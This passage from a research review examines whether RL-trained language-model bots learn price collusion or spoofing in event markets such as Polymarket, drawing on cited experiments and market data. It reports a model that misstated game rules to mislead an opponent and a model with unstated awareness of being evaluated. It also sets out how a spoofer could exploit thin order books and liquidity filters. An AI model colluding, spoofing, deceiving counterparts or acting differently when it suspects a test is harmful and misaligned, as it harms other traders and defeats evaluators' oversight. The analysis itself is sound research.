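Most of the training runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, in sessions of 16 periods. Before training, it charged about 7.40 on average in a market where the monopoly price is 1.925, and it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. Tran and Yu trained it with GRPO, the group-comparison method described in the first section. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run with each partner. Gains and losses are in units of one period's competitive profit, added up over nine periods:

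| Training partner | Price charged with a copy | Profit relative to competition | Copy's response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself (self-play) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Through self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost whatever its rival did. The competitive markup was 0.47, and a price cut lost money only because the price was already near the competitive level. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts by ten, the model still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

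In the trading market, self-play led to a similar habit. When noise orders had a standard deviation of 2, the model learned to order exactly the value shown in its prompt. This happened to be slightly less than the cartel's order, so the collusion index was 1.18 and profits were 15% above the competitive level. In a separate run with half as much noise, the model learned the same rule, but the index was −1.62, meaning that it traded far more aggressively than competition would require. A model credited only for current profit also learned to order the value, so the threat of retaliation cannot explain the habit.

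The scripted seller played tit-for-tat, opening at the monopoly price and then charging whatever the model had charged in the previous period. If the model undercut the seller, it won customers for one period, but the seller matched the cut in the next, so the model learned to keep its price high. When training credited the model with only the current period's profit, it undercut the seller until prices were competitive.

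The model had learned to be deterred by punishment, but not to punish rivals itself. In all three runs, two copies of the model charged twice their cost, and neither reacted when the other cut its price. Training against a scripted punisher in the trading market had the same effect. The copies traded at nearly the cartel's level, and neither responded when the other traded more.

The cheater was a scripted seller that charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10–25% about half the time. It usually returned to the monopoly price soon, whether or not the model had responded. The model learned to match the cheater's last price, which was profitable because the cheater had often raised its price again by the time the model matched a cut. Under the demand formula, a seller whose rival charges the monopoly price earns about 0.41 by charging 1.59 and 0.34 by charging the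 monopoly price too.

The model learned matching to exploit the cheater, but the same rule can enforce a cartel between two copies of the model. If both charge 2.00 and one cuts to 1.80, the one that cuts gains 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. In the next period, the other drops to 1.80 while the first returns to 2.00, matching its rival's old price, and loses 0.43. In the run shown in the table, the lower price mostly persisted, which added to the loss.

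Agents trained with tit-for-tat and agents trained with the cheater reached nearly identical high prices and profits, so an index could not distinguish them. The audit did, even when Tran and Yu put one of each in the same market. The seller trained with the cheater matched its rival's price cut and made it unprofitable, while the seller trained with tit-for-tat ignored a cut and let its rival gain.

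### How reliable the enforcement was

Whether the copies enforced a high price depended on the training run. In four of the nine runs against the cheater, they held a high price and a firm that cut its price by 10% lost money, though only narrowly in two of those runs. In three others, they held a high price, but after a cut the two firms took turns being the cheaper one, so the firm that cut first came out ahead. In the last two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the share of runs that produce enforcement could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

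The table counts a price as high if it is at least halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price:

| Model and training | Runs | Copies held a high price | Copies enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, proximal policy optimisation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Larger Qwen3 models, GRPO | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 14 | 10 |

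Even the GRPO pairs of Qwen3-0.6B that enforced a high price did so only against large cuts. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the other copy matched them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both sellers gain when prices fall slightly. A patient seller could therefore lower the price in small steps. Some pairs also lost their high prices when Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, so they had partly learned a rule about numbers near 2.

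More self-play did not strengthen enforcement. After 50 further rounds of training against itself, the first cheater-trained model still matched a rival's price cut immediately, but its response then faded, and a 10% cut became slightly profitable. The copies always charged the same price in training, so they had nothing to learn from each other.

### Why no model learned the price war

Over a session, the model would have earned 5% more by answering each cheat with a price war than by matching it. A price war meant setting a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's price. This cost 27% of a period's competitive profit, but the cheater then stopped cheating for ten periods.

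None of the language models learned this on its own. Each of the nine runs included only 5 to 23 wars in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. Tran and Yu calculated that a war early in a session would have earned about one period's competitive profit more than matching, a strong signal to repeat it. The delay before that benefit was not the obstacle, because the training method credits an action with later profits.

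A general limit of reinforcement learning is that a language model can improve only on behaviour it has already sampled, as *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) explains. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that models trained with GRPO often settle on nearly identical outputs and stop exploring. Once all sessions in a group earn the same reward, none scores above or below the group average, so the model stops learning from its rewards.

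Larger models did not explore better in this respect. Untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters tried the war only twice in 31,543 answers. When training rewarded more varied answers, the model tried the war more often but did not adopt it, and its answers eventually became unreadable. With proximal policy optimisation, a model can keep learning even when all the sessions agree, but it still learned matching because it hardly ever tried the war.

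The prompt helps explain why the models learned to match a rival's price more easily than to wage a price war. It always included the rival's last price but never the price needed for a war. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34", low enough for a war against any cheat, most trained Qwen3-0.6B models opened at exactly that price, without provocation, and did not use it to respond to cheating. Training with the line present also failed, because the model undercut from the start, the cheater stopped cheating, and prices settled at the competitive level.

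Q-learners try every price at random, so they don't depend on a prompt's suggestions. After three million periods against the same cheater, 49 of 50 used the price war in at least a tenth of their answers. When training was closer in length to the language models' roughly 100,000 periods, only one in 50 used it at all.

### Forcing the war into training

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and credited the model as if it had chosen that response. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars, doing so in 30–58% of the responses it chose itself. Its rival cheated about 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the competitive level.

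In variations on this experiment, the model did not learn the price war if the forced examples earned no credit. When the researchers forced the same low price even though nobody had cheated, the model started charging it unprovoked but rarely used it in response to cheating. Forcing random prices taught the model the price war in two of three runs, though more slowly. This worked because some of the random prices were low enough to count as a war.

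Agents that had learned the price war did not reliably use it to enforce prices when copies played each other. The copies settled near 2.00 in all four runs, but only one pair responded to cuts from that price with a war, and every cut tested against it lost money. The other three pairs mostly used the war in conditions like those of their training. Two did so after a cut from the monopoly price, where the cheater had always started, and one did so early in a session. At 2.00, these three pairs matched a 10% cut just once, so the cut was profitable.

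A learned price war can also destroy the profits it might protect. When Tran and Yu forced only 3% of answers, one run produced copies that slightly undercut each other and then fell into a price war at or below cost in all 40 test sessions.

### Other ways to train a punisher

In studies of simpler games, too, ordinary training did not teach language models to enforce cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of models by self-play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing goods. All of them ended up playing greedily, even those that had cooperated more at first.

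Piche and colleagues got a different result by changing how the model earns credit. In simplified form, their method uses

credit = own gain now + c × own recent gains × rival's gain now

where c is a positive constant and all gains are relative to the average. If the model has been doing well, it earns extra credit for actions that help its rival. If it has been doing badly, it earns extra credit for actions that hurt its rival. Models trained this way learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish greedy players, although two of eight runs still turned greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 2.96 points per round against each other, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed the added term.

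Piche and colleagues found that a new model learned to cooperate when trained against one of these punishers, but learned to take advantage of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without the punishers' training. The new model sometimes misstated the rules to persuade its opponent to accept less, so rewarding profit can teach a language model to mislead when the other side believes it.

The added term requires the rival's rewards during training. Competing firms would not normally share these, but one firm training several bots would have them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a method that needs only the record of both players' moves. When two small models trained independently, they settled on mutual defection. The researchers then updated one model only after its rival had been updated several times, so that its reward included the effect of its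 play on the rival's learning. That model learned to steer the rival into outcomes it could exploit. The method depends on the rival continuing to learn from their games.

RL can also teach models to pay attention to other players. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that trained models became good at inferring hidden roles and predicting other players' decisions. Such games reward working out what other players will do, which a seller has no need to do when its rival is a copy that always charges the same price.

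### Q-learners under the same audit

In the pricing game, Tran and Yu's Q-learners lowered their price by 1.3 times a rival's cut, and the rival lost money on the cut. The audit therefore counts them as punishing. But they also lowered their price by about as much when a rival raised its price, so their response was not specific to undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and argue that these programs have no punishment strategy. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of their 1,024 pairs, but in 914 pairs prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so those pairs would recover from any disturbance, whatever its cause. When the researchers matched programs from different pairs without further learning, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. They also tested the programs against a seller that would charge a high price until someone undercut it,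 then the competitive price from then on. Within four periods, 77% had undercut it.

The two studies differ mostly in the deviations they test. Tran and Yu test deviations lasting a single period, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also look for the best deviation of any length. When they retrained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best deviation fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. The "punishes" finding therefore shows only that a brief price cut is unprofitable, and the same caution applies to the language models that matched price cuts.

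In Tran and Yu's main trading setting, the Q-learners had a collusion index of 0.86. But when one traded more, the other did not respond, and the one that deviated gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Q-learners that considered only current profit held back even more. The restraint disappeared when the Q-learners also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed, which suggests that over-pruning bias caused it.

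With little noise, the setting where Dou and colleagues had found price triggers, the other trader did respond to a deviation by increasing its order. The increase averaged only 0.41 units per unit of value, in a market where the competitive order is about 167. Deviating was still profitable, with a gain of about 1% of a period's competitive profit. This supports the direction of the earlier finding, but not the claim that the response was strong enough to deter deviation.

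### Prompted models under the same audit

None of the prompted traders punished a rival unless told to. Two of 140 tests showed a statistically significant response, about as many as chance would produce. The traders' profits were mostly at or below the competitive level, so they had no collusive profits to protect.

Some of them nevertheless had cartel-like indices, because they barely adjusted their orders to the amount of noise trading. Two Qwen3-8B traders each ordered 0.80 units per unit of value when noise was low and 0.93 when it was four times as high. The competitive order is 0.35 in the first market and 1.41 in the second, so the pair's index rose from −5.10 to 1.37.

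GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning did adjust to noise, but it ordered about half of what it would order alone, whether it had one rival or two. With one rival, that happens to be close to a cartel member's share. GPT-5.5, the most advanced model in the trading tests, ordered close to the competitive amount in both cases.

GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted models in the pricing game that punished a rival's price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller considering only current profit would have followed about 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. In one of those two sessions, Tran and Yu kept the history and the model's written plan but told the model to consider only the current period. Its response to a cut fell to 40%, so it dropped its plan to match cuts when future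 profits no longer counted.

The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. Several open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none of these models retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none threatened a rival that traded too much, and the traders did not respond to deviations.

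Past prices can mislead in the same way. Fish and colleagues treated the link between an agent's price and its rival's previous price as evidence of punishment. When Tran and Yu told the open model gpt-oss-20b to ignore future profits, that link was twice as strong as in GPT-4.

### Limits of the experiments

The trained models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, played only two-player markets, and trained for at most a few hundred rounds. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find strategies that these runs missed. Size alone is unlikely to be enough, since untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters almost never try the price war, but that finding does not cover the much stronger models available in late 2026. Real rivals would also be less rigid than the cheater, which stopped only if the price fell past a fixed threshold. If a smaller response had earned a smaller benefit,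 the models might have learned the price war gradually.

Neither market has an order book, so no agent could place and cancel a misleading order, and the experiments provide no direct evidence about spoofing. In the main trading runs, the market maker followed a fixed pricing rule, so a cartel's profits came from the market maker, not the noise traders. The audit forces only one-period deviations and could miss a rival that punishes only persistent cheating.

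### Training on forecasts and trading profits

Most other work that trains language models on market data rewards them for predicting events correctly. Afifi and colleagues trained a model this way that scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at forecasting. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) likewise trains a model on forecasting questions, some from Polymarket and Kalshi. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the Polymarket price itself as the correct answer. None of these training tasks includes other traders who could react to the model, so they cannot measure its effect on others.

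Profit figures from such studies can be hypothetical. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) calculated what its models would have earned by betting one share on each Polymarket question in a test set. The two best would have made $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430, mostly on questions where the market price was between 40 and 60 cents. The calculation assumes that the bets would not have changed market prices. Arora and Malpani include order books and fees in their tests of trading agents, but they replay recorded markets, so the other traders cannot respond to an agent's orders.

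Some projects reward models more directly for trading. *FinSMART* (2026) uses a market signal as the reward for training a model to judge the sentiment of financial text, and *Trading-R1* (2025) uses RL to train a language model for financial trading. Neither appears to measure the effect on other traders.

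## Do these results carry over to many language-model bots in a thin event market?

No published experiment seems to have combined language models trained on profit, an order book and an event contract. Whether such bots would collude or spoof must therefore mostly be inferred from how the experiments' markets differ from real event markets. Researchers have measured one real market, Polymarket, in detail. It settles trades on a public blockchain, which permanently records every completed trade.

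### Spreads, depth and fees

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. They were the 100 with the highest volume over four weeks and 500 drawn at random from those with at least 100 trades. Contracts priced near 50 cents typically had a spread of about 2 cents, or 4% of the price. For contracts under 10 cents, the typical spread was 18% of the price, which is less than a cent on a 5-cent contract.

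The best bid and best ask together held only about 14% of the contracts waiting at the ten best prices on each side. This suggests that a spoofer would need relatively few contracts to distort the simplest measure of order imbalance, in which a bot compares only the quantities at the two best prices. The spoofer would need about seven times as many to cause the same distortion in a measure that uses all ten prices on each side.

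Trading activity varies enormously between markets. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) covers every trade on the first version of the exchange, from November 2022 to April 2026. Excluding records that only reflect the platform's own routing, 1.3 million markets had a combined volume of $28.6 billion, an average of about $22,000 each. Each of Dubach's 100 largest markets had more than $4.5 million in volume in four weeks. The quietest had 100 trades, or one every seven hours if the market was open throughout.

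In the 6,223 markets where Qin and Yang could estimate price impact, a typical order moved the price by 0.15 cents permanently and another 0.18 cents temporarily. Their estimates for the thinnest of these markets were very unstable, and Dubach's selection rule excluded the quietest markets. Both datasets are therefore least informative about the contracts where a small order would move the price most.

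Fees can remove a spoofer's profit. In the invented spoofing sequence in the first section, the trader bought 50 contracts at 44 cents, sold them at 47 and gained 1.50 dollars before fees. Under the Kalshi fee schedule that Arora and Malpani give, a trader who accepts a waiting order pays 7% of price × (1 − price) per contract. Fees on the two trades would total 1.73 dollars, so the sequence would lose 23 cents. The trader would have to sell at 48 cents or more to make a profit.

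But fees may also make spoofing more profitable when it works. Qin and Yang estimate that the fees Polymarket introduced in 2026 widened the effective spread by about 0.8 cents in their main group of markets, though they warn that their margins of error are probably too small. Wider quotes raised the spoofer's profit in Gu and colleagues' simulations.

### How many traders can hold back together

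Most of the experiments with informed traders had only two. In the linear model described earlier, two traders who can see each other's orders can sustain a full cartel if the discount factor is at least 0.53. The model also gives a threshold for any number of traders with the same information.

Measure profit in units of the squared surprise divided by price impact. Each member of the cartel earns 1/(4N). A member who cheats for one round earns (N + 1)²/(16N²), and once everyone competes, each earns 1/(N + 1)². Suppose the traders value later profits as much as current ones but may not meet again. What matters then is the continuation probability, the chance after each round that the same traders will play another. If a single cheat ends the cartel for good, cheating does not pay when

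continuation probability ≥ (N + 1)² ÷ (N² + 6N + 1)

| Traders | Profit from cheating once, relative to a cartel share | Minimum continuation probability | Expected rounds, counting the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.85 | 6.5 |

With 20 traders, a cartel member can multiply its profit by 5.5 by cheating once. But the cartel is also worth more to a large group, because 20 competing traders earn so little that each would make 5.5 times as much in the cartel. This is why the threshold rises only slowly as the number of traders grows.

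Bots that trade every minute would easily reach 6.5 expected rounds. But the formula assumes that everyone notices cheating immediately. If noticing takes k rounds, the required probability is the kth root of the one in the table. Twenty traders who take ten rounds to notice would need a probability of 0.98, or about 60 expected rounds, which is still only an hour of trading at one decision a minute.

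Outsiders are a bigger problem for the cartel, because anyone with money and the same information can trade against it. By the same formulas, an outsider who knows the surprise earns 1/16 against a cartel of any size. That is five times what each member of a cartel of 20 would earn without the outsider.

The threshold also describes traders who understand their incentives, so it does not imply that learning programs will learn to form the cartel. Keppo and colleagues' prompted sellers coordinated much less well in groups of four or five than in pairs.

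### The closing date

Most of the experiments on collusion let the programs interact indefinitely, whereas an event contract ends. Suppose everyone knows that trading closes at noon on Friday. In the last round nobody can punish a cheat afterwards, so every trader competes. The traders know that cheating in the round before won't change this, so they compete then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Within a single contract, traders who reason this way cannot sustain a cartel through threats, however many rounds they play.

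Learning programs may not reason this way. A Q-learner cannot treat the last round differently if its state does not include the time left. Arora and Malpani's language-model agent could, because each prompt included the time to settlement. Some contracts also end at an uncertain time. For example, a contract on whether a minister will resign by December ends early if the minister does, although the December deadline still limits how long a threat can last.

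The temptation to cheat probably also grows as the closing date approaches. News that nearly decides an event often arrives close to the end, and in the linear model the gain from cheating grows with the square of the surprise. There is less reason to think the order book becomes thinner. Dubach found no separate effect of the time to closing on depth when comparing markets of similar duration, price and volume, but that comparison does not show whether an individual market's depth falls as its closing date approaches.

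Traders who meet again in other contracts can use those contracts to punish cheating. If ten bots trade a new weather contract every day, a bot that cheats on Monday can face harder competition on Tuesday. If we treat each contract as one round, with no fixed last round, the group can sustain the cartel when it is at least 75% likely to meet again the next day.

Event markets offer many opportunities of this kind. Sports and short-term price moves make up more than three quarters of the roughly one million ordinary yes-or-no markets in Qin and Yang's data, and such contracts often come in series. The largest traders also seem to meet repeatedly. About 12,000 wallets, the top 1% of those that supplied waiting orders, accounted for 84.1% of the volume from those orders.

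Individual markets are less concentrated than that figure suggests. The median market in Dubach's sample was as concentrated as one with 32 makers of equal size. In the most concentrated tenth of markets, the equivalent number was eight or fewer, and in the most extreme case two or three. A few makers are therefore most likely to recognise one another in the thinnest markets.

One firm can use several wallets, so a market may have fewer independent makers than it appears to. A bot that expects punishment can also return with a new wallet, which makes threats to punish it in other contracts less effective.

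### Who can see what

Dou and colleagues' traders had to infer their rivals' behavior from the price, which would be difficult on Polymarket. A typical order permanently moves the price by 0.15 cents, far less than the usual 2-cent spread, so one extra order from a rival would be hard to notice. Qin and Yang also found that orders tend to follow others in the same direction, at least at prices between 20 and 80 cents. A run of buying is therefore ordinary and does not prove that a rival has started trading more aggressively.

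Polymarket bots have a better source in the blockchain, which records the price, quantity, direction and both wallets for each completed trade. A new block appears about every two seconds. A bot could use these records to check whether a particular wallet had traded more than usual. This presumably makes cheating easier to punish than in a market where traders see only prices.

Spoofing is harder to trace. The public data feed shows changes in the quantity waiting at each price, but not who made them. If a trader cancels an order before any of it trades, the order never appears in the blockchain's record of completed trades. Other traders could therefore identify a wallet that broke a cartel, but not one that misled them with a fake bid. The feed also doesn't reliably show whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. When Dubach inferred this from the feed, the results matched the blockchain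 only about 59% of the time.

In a very thin contract, a bot may stand out even without any record of identities. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a 2026 paper on the security of language-model traders, notes that an agent's order in an options market may be the only one on display, so others can learn the agent's rule and trade against it. The paper recommends randomising the timing and size of orders. This would protect a bot from exploitation but make it harder for other bots to recognise deliberate restraint.

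### How much experience a bot can get

A bot that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. At that pace, Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, which needed 850,000 periods on average in one setting, would take 1.6 years. Dou and colleagues' trading programs needed at least 20 million periods, which would take 38 years, and the slowest would take about 95,000 years. Arora and Malpani's agent made a decision only every five minutes, and at that rate all of these would take five times as long. In a quiet contract, the bot would also learn nothing from many of its decisions, because nobody else would be trading.

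A developer with many bots could pool their experience. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of 3,505 bots that traded small cryptocurrency tokens with real money, all using the same language model. The fleet made 7.5 million decisions in 21 days, far more than Calvano and colleagues' programs needed on average, although each bot made only about 2,100. The bots were prompted, and were not trained on this record while they traded. A fleet trained on such a record could learn much faster than a single bot, but its bots would then share habits.

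Late and noisy payoffs also slow learning. A contract bought for 50 cents and held to settlement gains or loses 50 cents. If a strategy has an average edge of 2 cents, a bot needs about 2,500 independent contracts before that edge is twice the standard error. An edge this small is realistic. Qin and Yang found that the first large trade in a market predicted the outcome 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades.

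The developer could instead reward the bot for changes in the market price before settlement. But a bot that holds YES contracts would then earn a reward for pushing up their price, even if it could never sell them at that price.

Spoofing produces much quicker feedback because the bot can buy and sell within minutes. A developer who rewards completed trades does not have to wait for the event. This suggests that scarce experience hinders learning collusion more than learning spoofing. It matters less for habits that a model already has from pretraining.

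### When many bots run on the same model

If 40 bots buy the same contract within minutes, they may be working together. They may also have made the same forecast, copied a rising price or made the same mistake. Which of these happened affects how reliable the price is as a forecast.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. An automatic market maker set the price by formula. The copies tended to be wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.70 between their errors. The number of independent forecasters that would provide as much information as N correlated ones is

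effective forecasters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

This is about 1.4 for both ten copies and 1,000. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%.

Agents running on the same model gave correlated answers even when they answered separately, with no market price to follow. Across four model families, the average correlation within pairs was 0.68. Preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, seems to be part of the cause. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion.

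Mixing models helped somewhat. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten agents provide about as much information as 2.2 independent forecasters. The questions may exaggerate the problem, since they were chosen to expose common misconceptions. Bots that search for current news might disagree more, or they might all read the same articles.

If each bot's forecast is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, averaging ten independent forecasts would reduce the error to about 3.2 points, but with a correlation of 0.70 the error would only fall to 8.5. The bots will quickly move the price to the level their shared forecast implies, whether that forecast is good or bad. If it is bad, their agreement will make the wrong price look well supported. Better-informed traders can profit by correcting the price, but in a thin market they may not have enough money to outweigh the bots.

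When traders copy the market price, an existing error in it lasts longer. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) added a rich trader with a biased view to a simulated election market. This trader shifted the price roughly in proportion to its share of all the money in the market. The price recovered quickly in most settings, but it took longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn.

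Suppose, for example, that the price is 10 cents too high, and each bot's estimate is a weighted average of that price and its own correct evidence. The price moves to this estimate after each round. After five rounds, the error is 0.3 cents if the bots give the price half the weight, but 5.9 cents if they give it 90%. In a thin market, a trader may not need much money to cause the initial error.

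Coordinated restraint instead makes the price respond too little to news. In the linear model, ten competing bots with the same information move the price 91% of the way to their estimate, while a cartel moves it halfway. If the news is worth 20 cents, the price rises by about 18 cents with competing bots and 10 cents with a cartel. Restraint limits the damage when the shared estimate is wrong. A weak response does not prove coordination, because bots that are merely cautious would also cause one.

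The cryptocurrency fleet shows how strongly bots can move together without any evidence of coordination. Of the 3,454 active bots, 1,544 bought the same token within one hour. The average overlap between two bots' holdings rose from 30% to 47% over the three weeks. The fleet averaged about eight trades per token every ten minutes, so it is not very surprising that Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten bots sold within ten minutes. Most trading took place while other bots were trading in the opposite direction.

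A second fleet, trading other cryptocurrency contracts and mostly using simulated accounts, suggests one reason for such behavior. The bots' prompts listed nine contracts: the three with the largest price rises, the three with the largest falls and the three with the most trading. The bots chose the contract with the third-largest rise 1.75 times as often as the one with the fourth-largest, which was otherwise similar but not on the list. Bots with the same prompt can therefore crowd into the same contract simply because their software displays it.

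Such crowding could also resemble spoofing. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) warns that if many bots place and cancel orders on the same side of the book, they will distort its apparent depth much as a spoofer would, but the paper does not test this. If 40 bots each bid for 50 contracts and one news story makes them all cancel, 2,000 contracts of apparent demand disappear at once, even if no bot meant to mislead anyone.

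Forcing a bot to deviate, as in Tran and Yu's audit, could help distinguish coordination from such crowding. Bots running on the same model could still be coordinating, since some copies of the small model Tran and Yu trained matched each other's price cuts.

### Could displayed orders mislead a language model?

Some bots can see the order book. Arora and Malpani's agent saw the best bid and ask for each contract in every prompt and could request the full list of orders. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a large fake bid would change what such a bot does.

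Indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. The effect of the displayed list in Barton and colleagues' second fleet shows that a small change to a prompt can alter which contract a bot trades. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026) reports that a language model trained on simulated order-book events learned to produce valid sequences of orders but did not correctly track the state of the book. That model had to work out the state from past events, whereas a prompted bot can read the current orders, though it may still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

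A bot that trades on its own forecast should be harder to mislead than the agents in Byrd's simulation, which had only the order book to go on. If the bot thinks an event has a 60% chance and can buy the contract for 45 cents, it has good reason to buy regardless of the other bids in the book. A fake bid is more likely to affect its decision when the forecast is close to the price, or when the bot treats large orders as a sign that someone has better information. Bots that act as market makers are probably more exposed, because they have to adjust their quotes in response to the book.

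Timing also makes spoofing harder. A bot that checks the market every five minutes has only a 10% chance of seeing an order placed at a random time and displayed for 30 seconds. A spoofer who knew the schedule could place the order just before the check, but would have to leave it until the bot acted.

Spoofing could be more worthwhile when bots share a model, because a fake bid that misleads one bot will probably mislead others with the same model and prompt. Thin markets protect traders from spoofing partly because spoofers may find nobody to mislead, but many identical bots would remove that protection.

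Fake orders might also attract bots to a thin contract. In *Prediction Arena*, the agents on Polymarket searched for contracts using tools that filtered out markets with too little liquidity or volume. Such filters should keep bots away from many of the thinnest contracts, but if a filter measures liquidity by displayed orders, a spoofer could place enough of them for a thin contract to pass.

The existing tests leave these possibilities open. *Fake News, Real Crashes* omits the effect of the bots' own orders on prices. Arora and Malpani's replayed markets could show whether a bot reacts to an extra bid, but not whether a spoofer would profit, because the recorded traders cannot respond to new orders.

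### Do language models behave the same way in the laboratory?

Goldstein argues that laboratory results carry over because trading programs cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. This argument works well for Q-learners such as Dou and colleagues' programs, which observed only three numbers. If a real market produced the same three numbers, a trained program that no longer explored would place the same order.

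A language model also reads a description of its situation, and it may be able to tell from an unnamed product or a market without news that it is in an experiment. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated but did not always state it, so a model may suspect a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, the results could be biased in either direction. The model might avoid collusion that it would attempt with real money, or it might treat the market as a game in which nobody can get hurt and collude more readily. Comparing its behavior in realistic and obviously artificial markets would help, but it could suspect that both are tests.

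A model may also behave differently in another company's software. In both fleets that Barton and colleagues studied, owners could set limits with the same five sliders and add written instructions. In the first fleet, a slider for trading activity restrained bots whose instructions urged them to trade more. In the second, written instructions routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency. A prompt that prevents manipulation in the laboratory might therefore fail to prevent it in a different system.

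Simulated trading can also remove the conditions that make manipulation possible. The second fleet's simulated accounts always traded at the current market price, however large the order. A bot trained there would not learn that trading less can get it a better price, or that a displayed order can move other traders. In a thin event market, it might use order sizes that never worsened its price in training.

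## What has been seen on real event markets, and does the law reach a bot that spoofs or colludes?

Many bots already trade on event markets. Most public information about these bots comes from their profits and completed trades, which show little about how a bot chooses its orders.

### What the bots are known to do

In March 2026, 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets on Polymarket were bots, according to Chepkova (*Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, 2026). This count does not measure the bots' share of trading volume. Two months later, Chepkova called that share significant but gave no figure (*Prediction Markets Are Becoming Algorithmic Trading Venues as AI Moves In*, 2026).

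*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. We can't tell from this figure how much of the trading was automated, because a person can easily make 100 trades by hand.

Most of the bots Chepkova describes profit from speed and arbitrage. If YES costs 46 cents and NO costs 51, a bot that buys both pays 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar. One wallet reportedly turned $300 into more than $400,000 in a month by trading 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts whenever Polymarket's prices lagged behind those on crypto exchanges. Chepkova cites an estimate that arbitrageurs took about $40 million from Polymarket in the year to April 2025. A bot following a fixed rule could make all of these trades, so the profits are not evidence of learning.

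Some bots use newer methods. Chepkova mentions Polystrat, which its developer describes as an autonomous AI agent that trades on Polymarket for its user, and Elastics, a startup that raised $2 million to build AI agents for prediction markets. Nobody seems to have published how many bots run on language models, or how many developers have trained bots by RL on trading profits.

### Wash trading

The best-documented form of suspicious trading on event markets is wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves or a partner to fake activity. Estimates of how much occurs depend heavily on the method.

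Dubach flagged trades with the same wallet on both sides and pairs of wallets that swapped roles within about four minutes. The flagged share was 1% in the median Polymarket market and 22% in the worst. These figures are lower bounds because the method misses schemes that pass contracts around a larger group.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) looks for such groups and flags 13.8% of traded shares in the Polymarket markets it covers. Each account's starting score is the share of its trading in markets where it ended with no position. The method then repeatedly averages that starting score with the scores of the account's trading partners. Two accounts that trade only with each other and always end with no position both keep a score of 1. An honest market maker also ends with no position, but its score falls to 2/3 if its customers all trade only with it and hold their contracts to settlement.

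*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses a simpler warning sign, flagging wallets that trade mostly with a few others. Its index squares each trading partner's share of a wallet's volume and adds the results, with a threshold of 0.5. The paper flagged 17.7% of wallets, which accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent on purchases. A wallet with a single trade scores 1, and a wallet that traded equal amounts with two strangers scores 0.5, so many of the flagged wallets may belong to people who rarely trade.

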